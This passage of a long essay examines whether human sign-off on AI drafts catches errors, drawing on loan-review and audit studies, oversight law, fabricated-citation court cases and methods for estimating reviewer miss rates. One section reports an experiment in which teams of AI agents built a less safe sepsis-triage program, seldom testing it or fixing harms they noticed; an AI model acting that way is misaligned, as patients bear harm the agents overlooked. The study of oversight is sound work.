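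Risk managers' involvement cut defaults by more than half. In one comparison from before the change, 5.26% of loans that a loan officer could approve alone defaulted within two years, compared with 1.77% of loans with similar ratings that were just risky enough to need a risk manager.

The risk managers never met the borrowers and worked from the documents the loan officer sent them, but they had different incentives. The bank paid loan officers according to how much they lent and risk managers a fixed salary, and people at the bank blamed excessive defaults on risk management, not on the loan officers. The risk manager also had the final say. In one case, the applicants wanted to buy an old house that clearly needed work they hadn't budgeted for. The risk manager, who unlike the loan officer had no reason to overlook this and had a reason to refuse the loan, refused it.

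To counter defensive refusals, the bank also had an implicit commitment that risk managers would accept a certain share of applications. They accepted about 80%. If refusals alone halved the default rate, the refused applicants would have defaulted at about three times the average rate. With an average of 5%, about 15% of them would have defaulted and most would have repaid. Whether the control was worth its cost therefore depends partly on the profit the bank lost by refusing applicants who would have repaid.

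Refusals may not explain the whole effect. In his slides on the study, Berg compares risk managers to the "devil's advocate" who argued against candidates for sainthood in the Catholic Church. The advocate knew no more than anyone else and candidates seldom failed, but his presence made their supporters behave. If risk managers work the same way, part of the benefit will disappear when an AI system prepares the application, because the prospect of a refusal doesn't deter it.

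#### Business loans at Swiss banks

*Internal Control and Strategic Communication within Firms* (Brown, Schaller and colleagues, 2015) studied 10,568 credit ratings of small businesses at six Swiss banks. A loan officer proposed each rating on a scale from 1 to 8, partly by answering questions about matters such as the quality of the firm's management. For 77% of the ratings, a credit officer then had to approve or correct the proposal. As at Berg's bank, only the loan officers had an interest in lending more.

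Loan officers proposed better ratings when they knew someone would review the ratings. About one in five such ratings was a notch higher than it would otherwise have been. Credit officers reversed about one in eight of the inflated notches. They mostly corrected loan officers' open overrides of the computer's rating, and seldom changed favourable answers about management. Experienced loan officers seem to have understood this, because they relied more on those answers and less on overrides.

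At the two banks with data on defaults, the loan officers' own adjustments helped predict which firms would default, whether or not anyone reviewed them, but the credit officers' corrections didn't. Brown and colleagues conclude that the control didn't improve the information in the ratings.

The finding about inflation is less certain than it looks, because some banks reviewed nearly every rating and others almost none, and the banks may have differed in other ways. At the one bank with substantial numbers of both reviewed and unreviewed ratings, the effect was about half as large and not statistically significant once Brown and colleagues controlled for the loan officers' experience. The test of corrections also includes only 161 defaults.

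#### Why the results differ

In both studies, the second person had different incentives from the first and the authority to disagree, so neither incentives nor authority explains the different results. A more likely explanation is that Berg's risk managers could check a mortgage application against an income statement and a property appraisal, while the credit officers in Brown and colleagues' study had little evidence for checking a loan officer's opinion of a firm's managers. Berg also measured defaults on loans that risk managers could refuse outright, while Brown and colleagues looked at corrections to a rating.

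Hard data don't remove the problem entirely. Berg, Puri and Rocholl (2020) found in *Loan Officer Incentives, Internal Rating Models, and Default Rates* that loan officers paid by volume manipulated even ratings that a computer calculated from hard data alone. In the mortgage study, Berg had to track changes to loan officers' entries in case the officers were adjusting applications to avoid the risk manager.

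Employees who want an AI draft approved could do something similar. If reviewers always check the figures but never the description of the customer's circumstances, a sales team can keep the figures accurate and ask the AI system for a more favourable description. Even a reviewer with good reason to object needs the customer's own documents to see what has changed.

### Second partners on company audits

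American audit firms must have a second partner, or someone of equivalent rank, review each audit of a listed company. The reviewer examines the audit team's main judgements and can't have led the same audit in either of the previous two years. The firm can't release its report without the reviewer's approval.

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) inspects audit firms, and its *Inspection Observations Related to Engagement Quality Reviews* (2023) reports that the share of inspected firms with at least one problem in these reviews rose from 37% in 2020 to 42% in 2022. In 82% of the inspectors' written comments about these problems, the reviewer had missed faults in the audit that the inspectors later found. Only 5% concerned firms that hadn't done a review, and 6% concerned poor documentation.

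Reviewers' competence and authority evidently weren't enough. The PCAOB tells firms to schedule enough time for the review and for the audit team to respond to the reviewer's comments. It also took action against a firm that lacked adequate policies to keep partners' workloads manageable. Reviewers have another reason to go easy, since they work for a firm that wants to finish on time and keep the client.

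Like the public bank cases, these figures can't give a miss rate. The PCAOB's *Staff Update on 2024 Inspection Activities* (2025) comes closer to an escape rate. In 39% of the audits inspected in 2024, down from 46% the year before, the firm had issued its opinion without enough evidence. The companies' accounts weren't necessarily wrong, and the rate for all audits may be lower because the PCAOB chose some of these audits for their risk.

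For the four largest firms, the rate fell from 20% in 2024 to 8% in 2025. Ernst & Young's fell from 28% to 5%, which the firm attributed to a $1 billion investment in technology and staff, according to Accounting Today's *PCAOB inspection reports of largest audit firms show improvements*. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True* (2026) gives reasons to doubt the improvement. The earlier trend pointed to a rate of 14% to 17%, and in the meantime the Securities and Exchange Commission had replaced most of the PCAOB's board and cut its budget. Firms can also challenge draft findings before anyone outside sees them.

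The post describes this as speculation. The process is confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether the audits improved or the inspectors' findings were dropped. Similarly, if managers could remove refusals from the record, a company couldn't tell whether a fall in refused AI drafts meant that the drafts had improved.

### What bank supervisors call effective challenge

In 2011 the Federal Reserve told banks to subject their statistical models to "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by objective, informed people who can find a model's limitations and bring about changes. It said this depends on "a combination of incentives, competence, and influence".

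Competence, incentives and influence each address a different reason reviews fail. A reviewer without competence can't see the error, one without incentives doesn't look for it, and one without influence can't stop the draft from going out even after finding it.

On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other bank regulators jointly replaced the 2011 guidance with *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The new text keeps effective challenge but describes it in terms of expertise, independence, and the standing and influence to bring about change. Incentives now appear only in a passage on conflicts of interest, such as those between model builders and validators.

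Banks can't rely on the new guidance as a standard for reviewing AI drafts. It excludes generative AI and AI agents, which it calls "novel and rapidly evolving", and supervisors won't criticise a bank merely for not following it. According to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from another regulator, the agencies plan to ask for information on how banks use these systems. Effective challenge is still a useful test for reviews of AI drafts, and the older wording suits them better because it makes incentives a separate condition.

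### Responsibility in teams of AI agents

AI agents that work in teams can also leave problems for each other to deal with. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) gave software tasks either to one agent or to a team of one manager and eight programmers, all running the same Claude model. One task was to build a program that decided which hospital patients to treat for sepsis. The program had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient, but it was impossible to do both.

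Teams of agents built less safe programs than single agents did. With the most capable model tested, the share of sepsis cases that the teams' programs caught was about 59 percentage points lower, though with two older models the gaps were only one and five points. Agents in teams were less likely to test the whole program, and when they noticed harm to patients, they were less likely to try to fix it. Differences in testing, noticing and fixing statistically accounted for 84% of the gap in this task. The link was weaker in a second task, a news recommender.

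Having agents review each other's work didn't reliably help, even when they had instructions to look for safety problems. Telling every programmer that it was personally responsible for the whole program's safety didn't reliably help either. Naming one programmer as safety lead, with authority to change any file, worked better. The most reliable arrangement combined a safety lead with a written safety specification from the manager.

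The experiment tested agents based on one company's models, so it provides no direct evidence about people. It is still useful to anyone planning to put several AI reviewers between an AI draft and the human approver, because adding reviewers may achieve little if none is responsible for the whole result.

### Changing the reviewer's position

#### Name one owner

Each draft should have one named person who is responsible for the decision to release it and has the authority to stop it. A sign-off that reads "Reviewed by the claims team" gives everyone on the team a reason to assume that a colleague looked. When two people must sign, they can be responsible for different questions, such as whether the claimant's policy covers flood damage and whether the amounts are right.

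#### Credit catches

A manager can record the serious errors a reviewer stops and use that record in pay or promotion decisions. Brown and colleagues cite an experiment by Cole, Kanz and Klapper in which loan officers screened applications more carefully when the bank rewarded the quality of loans rather than just their number.

Small rewards may have little effect, however. If the reviewer gets credit worth *b* minutes for each catch, the break-even rate in the model becomes κ / (*fc* − *R* + *b*). For a reviewer who bears a tenth of the cost of an error, credit worth an hour lowers the rate from 10% to only 4.5%. Getting back to 0.85% would take credit worth nine hours.

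Large rewards give reviewers a reason to report trivial faults as serious, so someone else should confirm each catch. As drafts improve, even an excellent reviewer will have fewer errors to find. Credit should therefore account for how many errors there were to catch, and a reviewer with a clean batch shouldn't lose pay for finding nothing.

#### Protect time and drop the quota

A cheaper option is to reduce what reviewers give up by spending time on checks. The organisation can set aside hours for review, when reviewers aren't expected to do other work, and stop ranking them by the number of drafts they clear. When one bank began paying some of its loan officers by volume, defaults rose by 28%, according to *Do Loan Officers' Incentives Lead to Lax Lending Standards*. Those officers brought in loans as well as assessing them, so someone who only checks might respond less strongly to volume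 incentives.

Without a target, some reviewers will work slowly for no good reason. A manager can look at a few of the slowest reviews and ask why they took so long, which is fairer than a quota because a difficult draft should take longer. Queue length is still worth tracking, but to judge whether the organisation has enough reviewers.

#### Make refusals stick

Someone must be able to overrule a reviewer, because reviewers make mistakes. That person should be outside the team that wants the draft released, and should give a signed, written reason. The reviewer should see the reason, and the original refusal should stay in the record. If overruled refusals often turn out to have been right, the problem is with the person overruling them.

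People can also get around a refusal by trying again. At the bank Berg studied, each loan officer always dealt with the same risk manager and so couldn't look for a more lenient one. With an AI system, a user can produce another version of a refused draft in seconds. Suppose every version contains the same fault and each review has an independent 17% chance of missing it. After four attempts, there is a 53% chance that at least one version has got through.

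To prevent this, the software can attach the unresolved question to the case rather than to the draft, so it reappears with every new version. The next reviewer should see the question, such as "Does the policy cover flood damage?", but not the earlier reviewer's answer.

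## Finding out whom a signature makes liable

Naming one reviewer as the owner of each draft gives that person a reason to check it. It also means everyone knows whom to blame when a wrong refusal letter goes out, even if the reviewer had no real chance to stop it.

A sign-off can reduce harm, because the reviewer may catch an error. It can also settle who must compensate the customer or face discipline, and it can bring the decision under a lighter legal regime, because some rules apply only when no person took part. Only catching errors requires anyone to read the draft. A signature on an unread draft can still determine who is blamed and may appear to satisfy a requirement for human involvement, so an organisation can get both benefits without paying anyone to check the draft.

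A lighter rule in the EU's AI Act requires organisations to label AI-generated text that they publish to inform people on matters of public interest. According to DLA Piper's *Deployer obligations under the AI Act*, the rule covers only text over which nobody exercised editorial control, and enforcement began on 2 August 2026. A publisher can therefore drop the label if someone reviews the text and takes editorial responsibility for it, but the Act doesn't specify how carefully that person must read.

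### Moral crumple zones

A car's crumple zone collapses in a crash to protect the driver. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that people who work with automated systems can protect the technology and its makers in a similar way. When the system fails, the nearest human operator takes the blame despite having had little control over what happened, and the technology and its makers keep their reputation.

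One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where a relief valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. An indicator light suggested that the valve had closed, but the light depended on the signal sent to the valve, not on the valve's position. Early accounts still put much of the blame on the operators.

Some operators who get the blame did have control. In 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona while its safety driver was looking at a phone. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment, and prosecutors did not charge Uber. Federal investigators criticised the driver's inattention and Uber's supervision of its drivers. The driver could have braked, so some of the blame was fair, but Uber had assigned one person to watch a car that seldom needed intervention.

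Whether someone is a crumple zone therefore depends on what they could have done, not on whether they were blamed. Gaube and colleagues warn that badly designed oversight can make people responsible for harm they have no power to prevent and create an illusion of human control.

### Green's objection to oversight rules

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies, many of which let a public agency use an algorithm on condition that a person oversees it. Green argues that people can't reliably do what these policies expect, so the condition offers little protection. But it makes a flawed algorithm look safe enough to adopt, and lets the agency and its supplier blame a front-line employee when something goes wrong.

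Green would require the agency to show, before adopting an algorithm, that using one is appropriate and that the proposed oversight works. The public would then have a say in whether the agency adopts the algorithm.

The weakest step in Green's argument is the claim that people can't do the job. Doctors missed about two thirds of the faulty replies in Biro's experiment, but risk managers at the bank Berg studied cut defaults by more than half, so people don't always fail. Green's proposal doesn't depend on a general rule that they do, because the agency would only have to provide evidence about its own reviewers.

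#### The case for a responsible person

A customer wrongly refused by an insurer needs someone who has to explain the refusal and put it right. If the insurer can reply that the system decided, the customer may have nobody to hold to account. An insurer that expects to pay for its mistakes also has a reason to invest in checking. On this view, removing the human signature because reviewers are unreliable would leave victims worse off and make companies more careless.

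*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) offers a philosophical version of this reply for AI agents that act too often for anyone to approve each step. The person who deploys such an agent sets its rules in advance, including when it must stop and ask, then inspects the results and revises the rules. Baum and colleagues argue that this person must answer for what the agent does, even when they are not at fault, because they had an earlier opportunity to take precautions. They call this strict moral answerability.

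Their account is a better answer to Green than a signature on every draft would be, because it places responsibility on someone who had a chance to prevent the harm. The manager who tripled the number of letters, not the reviewer, set the limit of three minutes per letter.

The argument about investment also works only if the loss reaches whoever decides how much checking to pay for. In the earlier example of 120 refusal letters a day, two more reviewers spent 720 minutes reading and saved about 1,360 minutes of later work. If customers or individual reviewers bore about half of the loss from each wrongful refusal, the insurer would no longer gain by hiring them. A signature that moves losses away from the insurer therefore weakens the insurer's incentive to pay for checking, which is supposed to justify the signature.

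An employee who signs is at more risk of discipline than of having to pay compensation. In many legal systems, employers must pay for harm their staff cause through negligence at work, so a clerk's signature rarely protects the insurer from a customer's claim, but it does identify someone for managers to dismiss. An independent professional, such as a lawyer, may face both the claim and discipline.

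### How responsible overseers feel

Software that helps an overseer can also change how responsible they feel. In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) had 274 people watch ten short videos from a simulated delivery drone. In each, the drone got into trouble and the participant had seven seconds to choose an action from a list of six or reject them all. A simulated AI system greyed out the actions it classified as unsafe. Depending on the group, six, four, two or only one of the actions could be chosen.

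In the last video, every action led to a crash. Participants then rated their agreement with statements such as "I was responsible for the crash of the drone" on a scale from 1 to 7. Those with only one action felt less responsible than the others. They also felt that they had understood less and done less to cause the crash. Ratings did not differ significantly among people with two, four or six actions.

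Participants left with one action made better decisions in the first nine videos, as one would expect when the software had removed every wrong answer and left them nothing to decide. But leaving two actions instead of six didn't measurably improve decisions.

Restricting the choice didn't clearly shift responsibility to anyone else. Ratings of the developer's responsibility stayed about the same. Faas and colleagues report no change for the AI system either in their summary, but their detailed results show a significant difference in its ratings between the groups with one and six actions.

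No choice of action could have prevented the crash in the last video, so people with six actions had no more power over the outcome than people with one, yet they felt more responsible. A review screen with several buttons might likewise make a reviewer feel responsible for an error that none of the buttons could have stopped. Faas and colleagues don't discuss this problem, although they warn designers against such pseudo-choices. Rejecting every action was one of them, since it couldn't save the drone, and participants did it in fewer than 2% of decisions.

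The participants were online volunteers with nothing at stake, and they rated their own responsibility. A customer, an employer or a judge might still blame an overseer who had only one button and felt no responsibility.

### What the law requires

A legal duty to have human oversight can mean that a person must be present, that someone must be able to intervene, or that the organisation must prove a real review took place.

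#### The EU's AI Act

The European Commission's *Article 14*, which gives the amended text of the EU AI Act, covers AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, stop the system, and stay aware of automation bias. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

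These articles require a capable person with the means to intervene, but not evidence that this person examined any particular output. It is also unclear how an inspector would judge the oversight. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) points out that nobody has set clear standards for when oversight is effective or when an overseer understands a system well enough.

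A stricter rule applies to remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd against a database. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. Police, migration, border and asylum authorities, which are among the most likely users of such systems, are exempt where the rule is disproportionate under EU or national law.

"Separately" suggests an independent check, but Article 14 doesn't specify whether the second person may know the first one's verdict. A recital, one of the explanatory passages before the articles, suggests it could be enough for the system to log the two verifications automatically. Two names in a log prove only that two people confirmed the match, just as a bank's log proves only that two people approved a payment.

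None of these duties applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Annex III covers uses such as hiring, credit scoring and pricing life and health insurance, but not handling a flood claim. Systems in use before the relevant date are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those used by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

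Missing technical standards were one reason for the delay. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, lists only one published standard for high-risk systems, on quality management. Companies that follow such standards can presume that they comply, but for now they have no official standard to follow for oversight.

#### Data protection law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already covers many AI-assisted decisions. Its Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Most of the exceptions come with a right to have a person intervene and to contest the decision.

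A real human decision therefore takes a case outside Article 22. This gives organisations a reason to add a person for show, which European regulators have tried to prevent. *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, from Spain's data protection authority (AEPD), quotes their guidelines, under which an organisation "cannot avoid the Article 22 provisions by fabricating human involvement". The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. Someone who routinely applies the system's output without influencing the result doesn't count as human involvement.

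In 2023, the EU's highest court rejected another way of avoiding responsibility, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. The agency calculated a score, and a lender decided whether to grant the loan. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender relied on it decisively. Having an employee at the end of the process doesn't change this if the score has already determined the outcome.

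How much review is enough remains uncertain, and *Consultation Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025) acknowledges that nobody has yet fully defined what makes intervention meaningful. More practically, the AEPD suggests examining whether the reviewer has authority, training, independence, information, tools and time, and whether anyone suffers for disputing a decision. It also suggests that organisations record the degree of human involvement when they assess a system's risks. Article 22 thus comes closer than the AI Act to requiring proof of real review.

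Misjudging this can be expensive. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) links an €825 million fine for Uber to Article 22. The European Commission has proposed changing the article, but *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), by the digital rights network EDRi, reports that a compromise draft among EU governments appeared to drop the change.

Britain changed its version on 5 February 2026, replacing a general ban with permission subject to safeguards, as Erskine-Fox explains in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*. The safeguards include telling people about the decision and letting them challenge it. According to the regulator's draft guidance, the ICO's *What is ADM?* (2026), they apply only to significant decisions made without meaningful human involvement. A company that wrongly counts a token reviewer as meaningful involvement could therefore leave a rejected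 applicant with fewer rights than if it had admitted that software made the decision. The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) finds evidence that organisations apply the test of meaningful involvement inconsistently.

#### American rules on insurance denials

Some US states regulate a narrower kind of decision, an insurer's refusal to cover treatment it considers medically unnecessary. Since January 2025, California has barred health plans from letting an AI tool make that decision. A licensed clinician competent in the relevant field must make it, after considering the treating doctor's recommendation and the patient's clinical history and individual circumstances.

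Arizona passed a similar law that took effect in July 2026. It requires a medical director to review each such denial individually, exercise independent medical judgement and not rely solely on anyone else's recommendation.

Unlike the AI Act's general oversight duties, both laws regulate what the clinician does. A doctor who clicks through a list without opening a file breaks both laws, even though a licensed person made every click. But neither law sets a minimum review time or requires a record of which documents the doctor opened, so a regulator may need the software's logs to prove a breach.

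| Rule | Position in December 2026 | What it demands |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, general oversight duties | Apply from December 2027 or August 2028 | A competent person who can intervene |
| AI Act, two-person rule for biometric matches | Applies from December 2027 | Two separate confirmations, but no proof of how carefully anyone looked |
| GDPR, Article 22 | In force | Real influence on the decision, if the organisation wants to treat it as human |
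| UK rules on automated decisions | In force since February 2026 | Meaningful involvement, or else safeguards |
| California and Arizona insurance laws | In force since January 2025 and July 2026 | A clinician's own decision on the individual case |

### Who signed and who paid

#### Invented court citations

Courts offer the clearest findings, because a lawyer who signs a filing vouches for it and a judge can look up the cases it cites. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a lawyer, Steven Schwartz, used ChatGPT to research a claim against an airline. Schwartz wasn't admitted to practise in that court, so a colleague, Peter LoDuca, signed the filing. LoDuca told the judge that he had read it for flow and grammar. He hadn't looked up any of the cases, several of which didn't exist.

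The judge fined both lawyers and their firm a total of $5,000, largely because the lawyers had stood by the invented cases after others questioned them. LoDuca had the power to refuse to sign and could have discovered the problem by looking up a single citation, so he wasn't a crumple zone in Elish's sense.

In *Noland v. Land of the Free*, a 2025 California appeal, 21 of the 23 case quotations in the opening brief were invented. The lawyer had written a draft, used ChatGPT to improve it and filed the result without reading it through. The court found the inventions itself and ordered him to pay it $10,000. It awarded nothing to the other side's lawyers because they hadn't noticed the inventions either.

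A signature can also make lawyers liable without making their firm liable. In *Johnson v. Dunn*, another 2025 case, a federal judge in Alabama reprimanded three lawyers from the firm Butler Snow over invented citations and removed them from the case, although only one had used ChatGPT. She didn't sanction the firm, because she found that it had taken reasonable steps to prevent this. That rewards firms for taking precautions, but it could also lead them to think a written policy is enough, unless judges ask whether anyone enforced it.

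The researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a public database of decisions involving invented material of this kind, which had passed 700 cases worldwide by the end of 2025. Many concern people who represented themselves, so the total isn't a count of lawyers' failures or of sanctions. It also leaves out every invented citation that nobody noticed.

#### Deloitte's report for the Australian government

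In 2025, under a government contract worth about A$440,000, Deloitte's Australian firm delivered a review of an automated system that penalises jobseekers. After the employment department published the report, Christopher Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, noticed references to works that didn't exist. The report also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment.

Deloitte issued a corrected version disclosing that the firm had used a language model for part of the work, and agreed to repay the final instalment of its fee. The department said the review's substance and recommendations hadn't changed. The report went out under Deloitte's name, and neither the firm's checks nor the department's caught the false references before publication.

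Deloitte bore part of the report's cost through the refund, and taxpayers paid the rest. The refund affected people at the firm who could pay for better checking, but it may not have been large enough to make them do so. The department had less reason to look closely at a document that a well-known firm had already vouched for, which is a common case of one reviewer relying on another.

#### Cigna's denials

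The evidence about the American health insurer Cigna comes from journalists' reporting and allegations in a lawsuit. In 2023 ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on software that compared patients' diagnoses with the tests and procedures on their bills. When the two didn't match the insurer's list, the software passed the claim to a company doctor for denial. According to internal records the journalists obtained, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way over two months in 2022 and spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

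At 1.2 seconds each, the 300,000 decisions would have taken about 100 hours in total. A former Cigna doctor told the journalists that doctors signed off on denials in batches without opening the patients' files. If so, the 1.2 seconds is an average over batches and doesn't measure how long anyone spent reading a claim.

Cigna disputed this account. It said the software was a simple sorting tool rather than AI, that it sped up payment for common, inexpensive procedures, and that patients had already received the treatment. Patients sued in California, and in March 2025 a federal judge allowed part of the case to proceed. Such a ruling means only that the allegations, if true, could support a claim.

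If the reporting is right, the doctors' signatures made a mismatch between codes count as a medical decision. Patients could then owe the provider whatever Cigna didn't cover. They could appeal, but the journalists described an internal estimate that only about 5% would. When so few people appeal, the insurer pays for few of its mistakes and has little financial reason to find them.

### A test for sign-off that only moves liability

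A designer or auditor can spot this kind of sign-off by asking whether the reviewer has time, information and the power to refuse. A reviewer who lacks any of these can't reliably catch errors, however conscientious they are. The designer or auditor can also look for a record of refusals, which is evidence of what happens in practice.

The minimum time a review takes is the number of items multiplied by the shortest time in which a person could read one. This can be compared with the hours the reviewer has. AEPD gives the example of someone who must oversee decisions on 100 reports of 100 pages every day, which means reading 21 pages a minute. Logged times may differ from actual reading time, because a reviewer may leave a file open over lunch or approve a batch after reading the items elsewhere.

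**Information.** A reviewer can catch an error only if they can see something that exposes it. LoDuca could have looked up the cases. The approver in the Revlon payment had the payment screen but also needed the manual. If a reviewer would have needed a document they couldn't open, their signature shows only that they were on duty.

**Power to refuse.** Reviewers with formal authority to refuse a draft may still be unable to use it. Simmons & Simmons' *EDPS Publishes Report on Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* summarises a case from the EU's data protection supervisor in which advisers were entitled to override a system's classifications, but heavy workloads, poor training, unclear guidelines and pressure from the organisation often stopped them from intervening effectively. It helps to ask who last refused a draft and what happened to the draft and to the reviewer. If nobody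 can remember a refusal, it also helps to check whether the software allows one.

Suppose 5% of drafts are faulty and the reviewer catches half of those. The chance that the reviewer refuses none of 400 drafts is about one in 25,000, so a record with no refusals would be strong evidence that nobody was checking. But if only one draft in 1,000 is faulty, the same reviewer has an 82% chance of refusing none of the 400. The record should include corrections as well as refusals, because many reviewers fix a draft instead of sending it back.

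An organisation that fails the test can either give the reviewer what is missing or stop calling the signature a review. If it does the latter, the person who decided to release the drafts unread should sign for them. An entry such as "released without individual review, on the authority of the head of claims" is accurate, and it puts the blame on someone who can hire more reviewers. In the EU it may also bring the decision under Article 22, which gives the head of claims a reason to have the clerk sign instead.

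## Testing whether review still catches errors

An insurer can give its reviewers time, information and the power to refuse, and still not know how many wrong letters they catch. It can't work this out from most of the figures it already collects.

### Why the usual figures mislead

Suppose two teams each review 1,000 drafts and approve 970. The first team had 40 faulty drafts and caught 30 of them. The second had 200 and also caught 30. Both teams have an approval rate of 97%, but the first released 10 faulty drafts and the second released 170. You can't tell from a high approval rate alone whether the drafts were excellent or the reviewers weren't checking them, which is also why the silent approvals in the code-review data were hard to interpret.

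A completed checklist has a similar weakness. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* gives the example of an item confirming that the overseer has a stop button. An auditor could tick that box even if nobody would notice a reason to press it. The paper's alternative is to have overseers monitor a system for a set period and count the bad outputs they detect, which takes more money and expertise.

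Complaints are a poor guide to how many errors review misses, because most people don't complain. If one in 20 wrongly refused customers complains, ten complaints in a year imply about 200 wrong refusals. Customers who were paid too much are even less likely to get in touch.

Few organisations seem to go beyond these figures. *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (2026), a survey of AI tools for investigators, calls human oversight the "most proposed and least evaluated" part of responsible use in that field. The only directly relevant evidence it found was a test in which ten expert reviewers accepted fake threat reports as often as real ones.

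### Review time and edits

Review software usually logs how long a draft stays open and how much of it the reviewer changes, so these figures are easy to get. If someone approves a refusal letter in four seconds, a manager should check that letter. But review time is only a rough measure of attention, since a nine-minute review may include a phone call and the average should fall as drafts improve. Logging whether the reviewer opened the customer's evidence is more useful, because a reviewer who didn't open it had nothing to compare the letter with.

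Edit rates are just as ambiguous. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* points out that scores based on text similarity don't show what content changed. A doctor who rewrites three sentences for tone would appear to have changed much more than one who corrects a single digit in a dose. It helps to sort a sample of edits into factual corrections and style changes. It also helps to keep the log that ICO's *Human review* calls for, which records each time a reviewer overrides the AI system and why, but neither method shows how many errors the reviewer missed.

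Someone has to look for errors in the finished work to find out whether review still catches them. *For the record*, a review of AI-drafted clinical notes, cites one such check on notes produced by speech recognition, where human review reduced clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%.

### Reviewing released drafts again

In a blind re-review, a second reviewer examines a random sample of released drafts without knowing what the first reviewer concluded. The second reviewer needs the source documents and more time than the first reviewer had. The organisation also has to decide beforehand what counts as an error. *Counting the Bandages* defines an error as anything the task's owner would send back.

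Suppose reviewers check 10,000 drafts in a month, correct 300 faulty ones, and release all 10,000. A re-review of 200 released drafts finds serious errors in four, so the escape rate is about 2%. At that rate, about 200 of the month's released drafts are faulty. Reviewers therefore missed about 200 of 500 faulty drafts, a miss rate of about 40%.

Four errors are too few for a precise estimate, though. The 95% interval for the escape rate is about 0.8% to 5%, which implies a miss rate between about 21% and 63%. The second person will also miss some errors, particularly if they expect released drafts to be clean. Mixing in some drafts with known errors gives them less reason to expect that, and measures how many errors they miss.

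### Estimating what two reviewers both missed

If two people independently check the same batch, the overlap between their findings gives an estimate of how many errors neither found. Suppose the first finds 40 errors, the second finds 30, and 24 appear on both lists. The first reviewer found 24 of the second's 30, or 80%. If they also found 80% of all the errors, their 40 imply a total of 50. The two lists contain 46 different errors, so about four are still in the drafts. In general,

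errors missed by both = (found only by the first × found only by the second) / found by both

which here is 16 × 6 / 24 = 4.

Webster and Kemp (2012), in *Estimating Omissions from Searches*, trace the method to an 1896 study of fish migrating into a Danish fjord, and note that it works for any search for a finite number of items. Software engineers adopted it for code and design inspections. According to *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026), Eick and colleagues applied it to 13 review sessions but couldn't check their estimates because they didn't know the true number of defects.

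The method fails badly when reviewers have the same blind spots. In the earlier example of 400 obvious errors and 100 subtle ones, each reviewer would find 400 errors, of which 365 would be on both lists. The formula gives 35 × 35 / 365, or about three errors missed by both, when the real number is 65. It greatly overstates how well the reviewers perform because they find mostly the same errors.

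Researchers who use capture-recapture to count deaths and diseases also have to deal with dependence between sources. *Capture-recapture analysis of all-cause mortality data in Bohol, Philippines* found that two official sources depended heavily on each other, so it merged them and compared the result with church records. Similarly, it makes sense to count two reviewers who trained together as one and to add a reviewer from another department. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* recommends at least three sources, because nobody can assess the dependence between two without a third.

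False alarms, by contrast, raise the estimate. If the six errors that only the second reviewer found are harmless, the estimated total falls from 50 to 40 and the estimated number of undiscovered errors falls to zero. Someone therefore has to confirm each finding before doing the calculation. Even then, it is best to treat the result as a minimum.

### How many clean drafts are enough

The insurer may eventually want to stop reviewing a type of draft because the AI system rarely gets it wrong. Given the refusal letter's costs, checking is no longer worthwhile below the break-even error rate of about 0.85%. To show that the error rate is that low, the insurer has to audit drafts before any reviewer corrects them.

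If a share *q* of drafts is faulty, the chance that *k* random drafts are all sound is (1 − *q*)^*k*. When *q* is 0.85%, the chance of 352 sound drafts in a row is about 5%. An insurer that audits 352 random drafts and finds no errors can therefore claim with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 0.85%. For other low error rates, dividing three by the rate gives the approximate number of drafts to audit. At 15 minutes per draft, auditing 352 takes 88 hours.

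The sample has to be random and its size fixed in advance, because anyone who keeps auditing until they get a clean run of 352 will eventually get one. A sample with one error would have to contain about 560 drafts to support the insurer's same claim. Auditors also miss errors. If they catch only three quarters of them, the number of clean drafts required rises from 352 to about 470.

A good system can easily fail this test. A system with a true error rate of 0.2%, less than a quarter of the limit, has only a 49% chance of producing 352 clean drafts. A failed audit is a reason to keep reviewing, but it doesn't prove that the system's error rate is above the limit.

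Lijo's experiment with company financial figures ended with an audit of this kind. One AI model made no mistakes of its own in 140 briefs, which puts its error rate below 2.1%. In that experiment, checking was worthwhile only if the error rate was above 4.5%, and 67 error-free briefs would have been enough to show that it was below that threshold. Lijo admits that this calculation is generous, since the 140 briefs came from only 20 sets of filings and weren't fully independent.

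### Planting known errors

Released drafts contain few errors, so an auditor has to re-review many drafts to learn much about the reviewers. Planting known mistakes, called seeded errors, among real drafts measures more directly how often reviewers miss errors.

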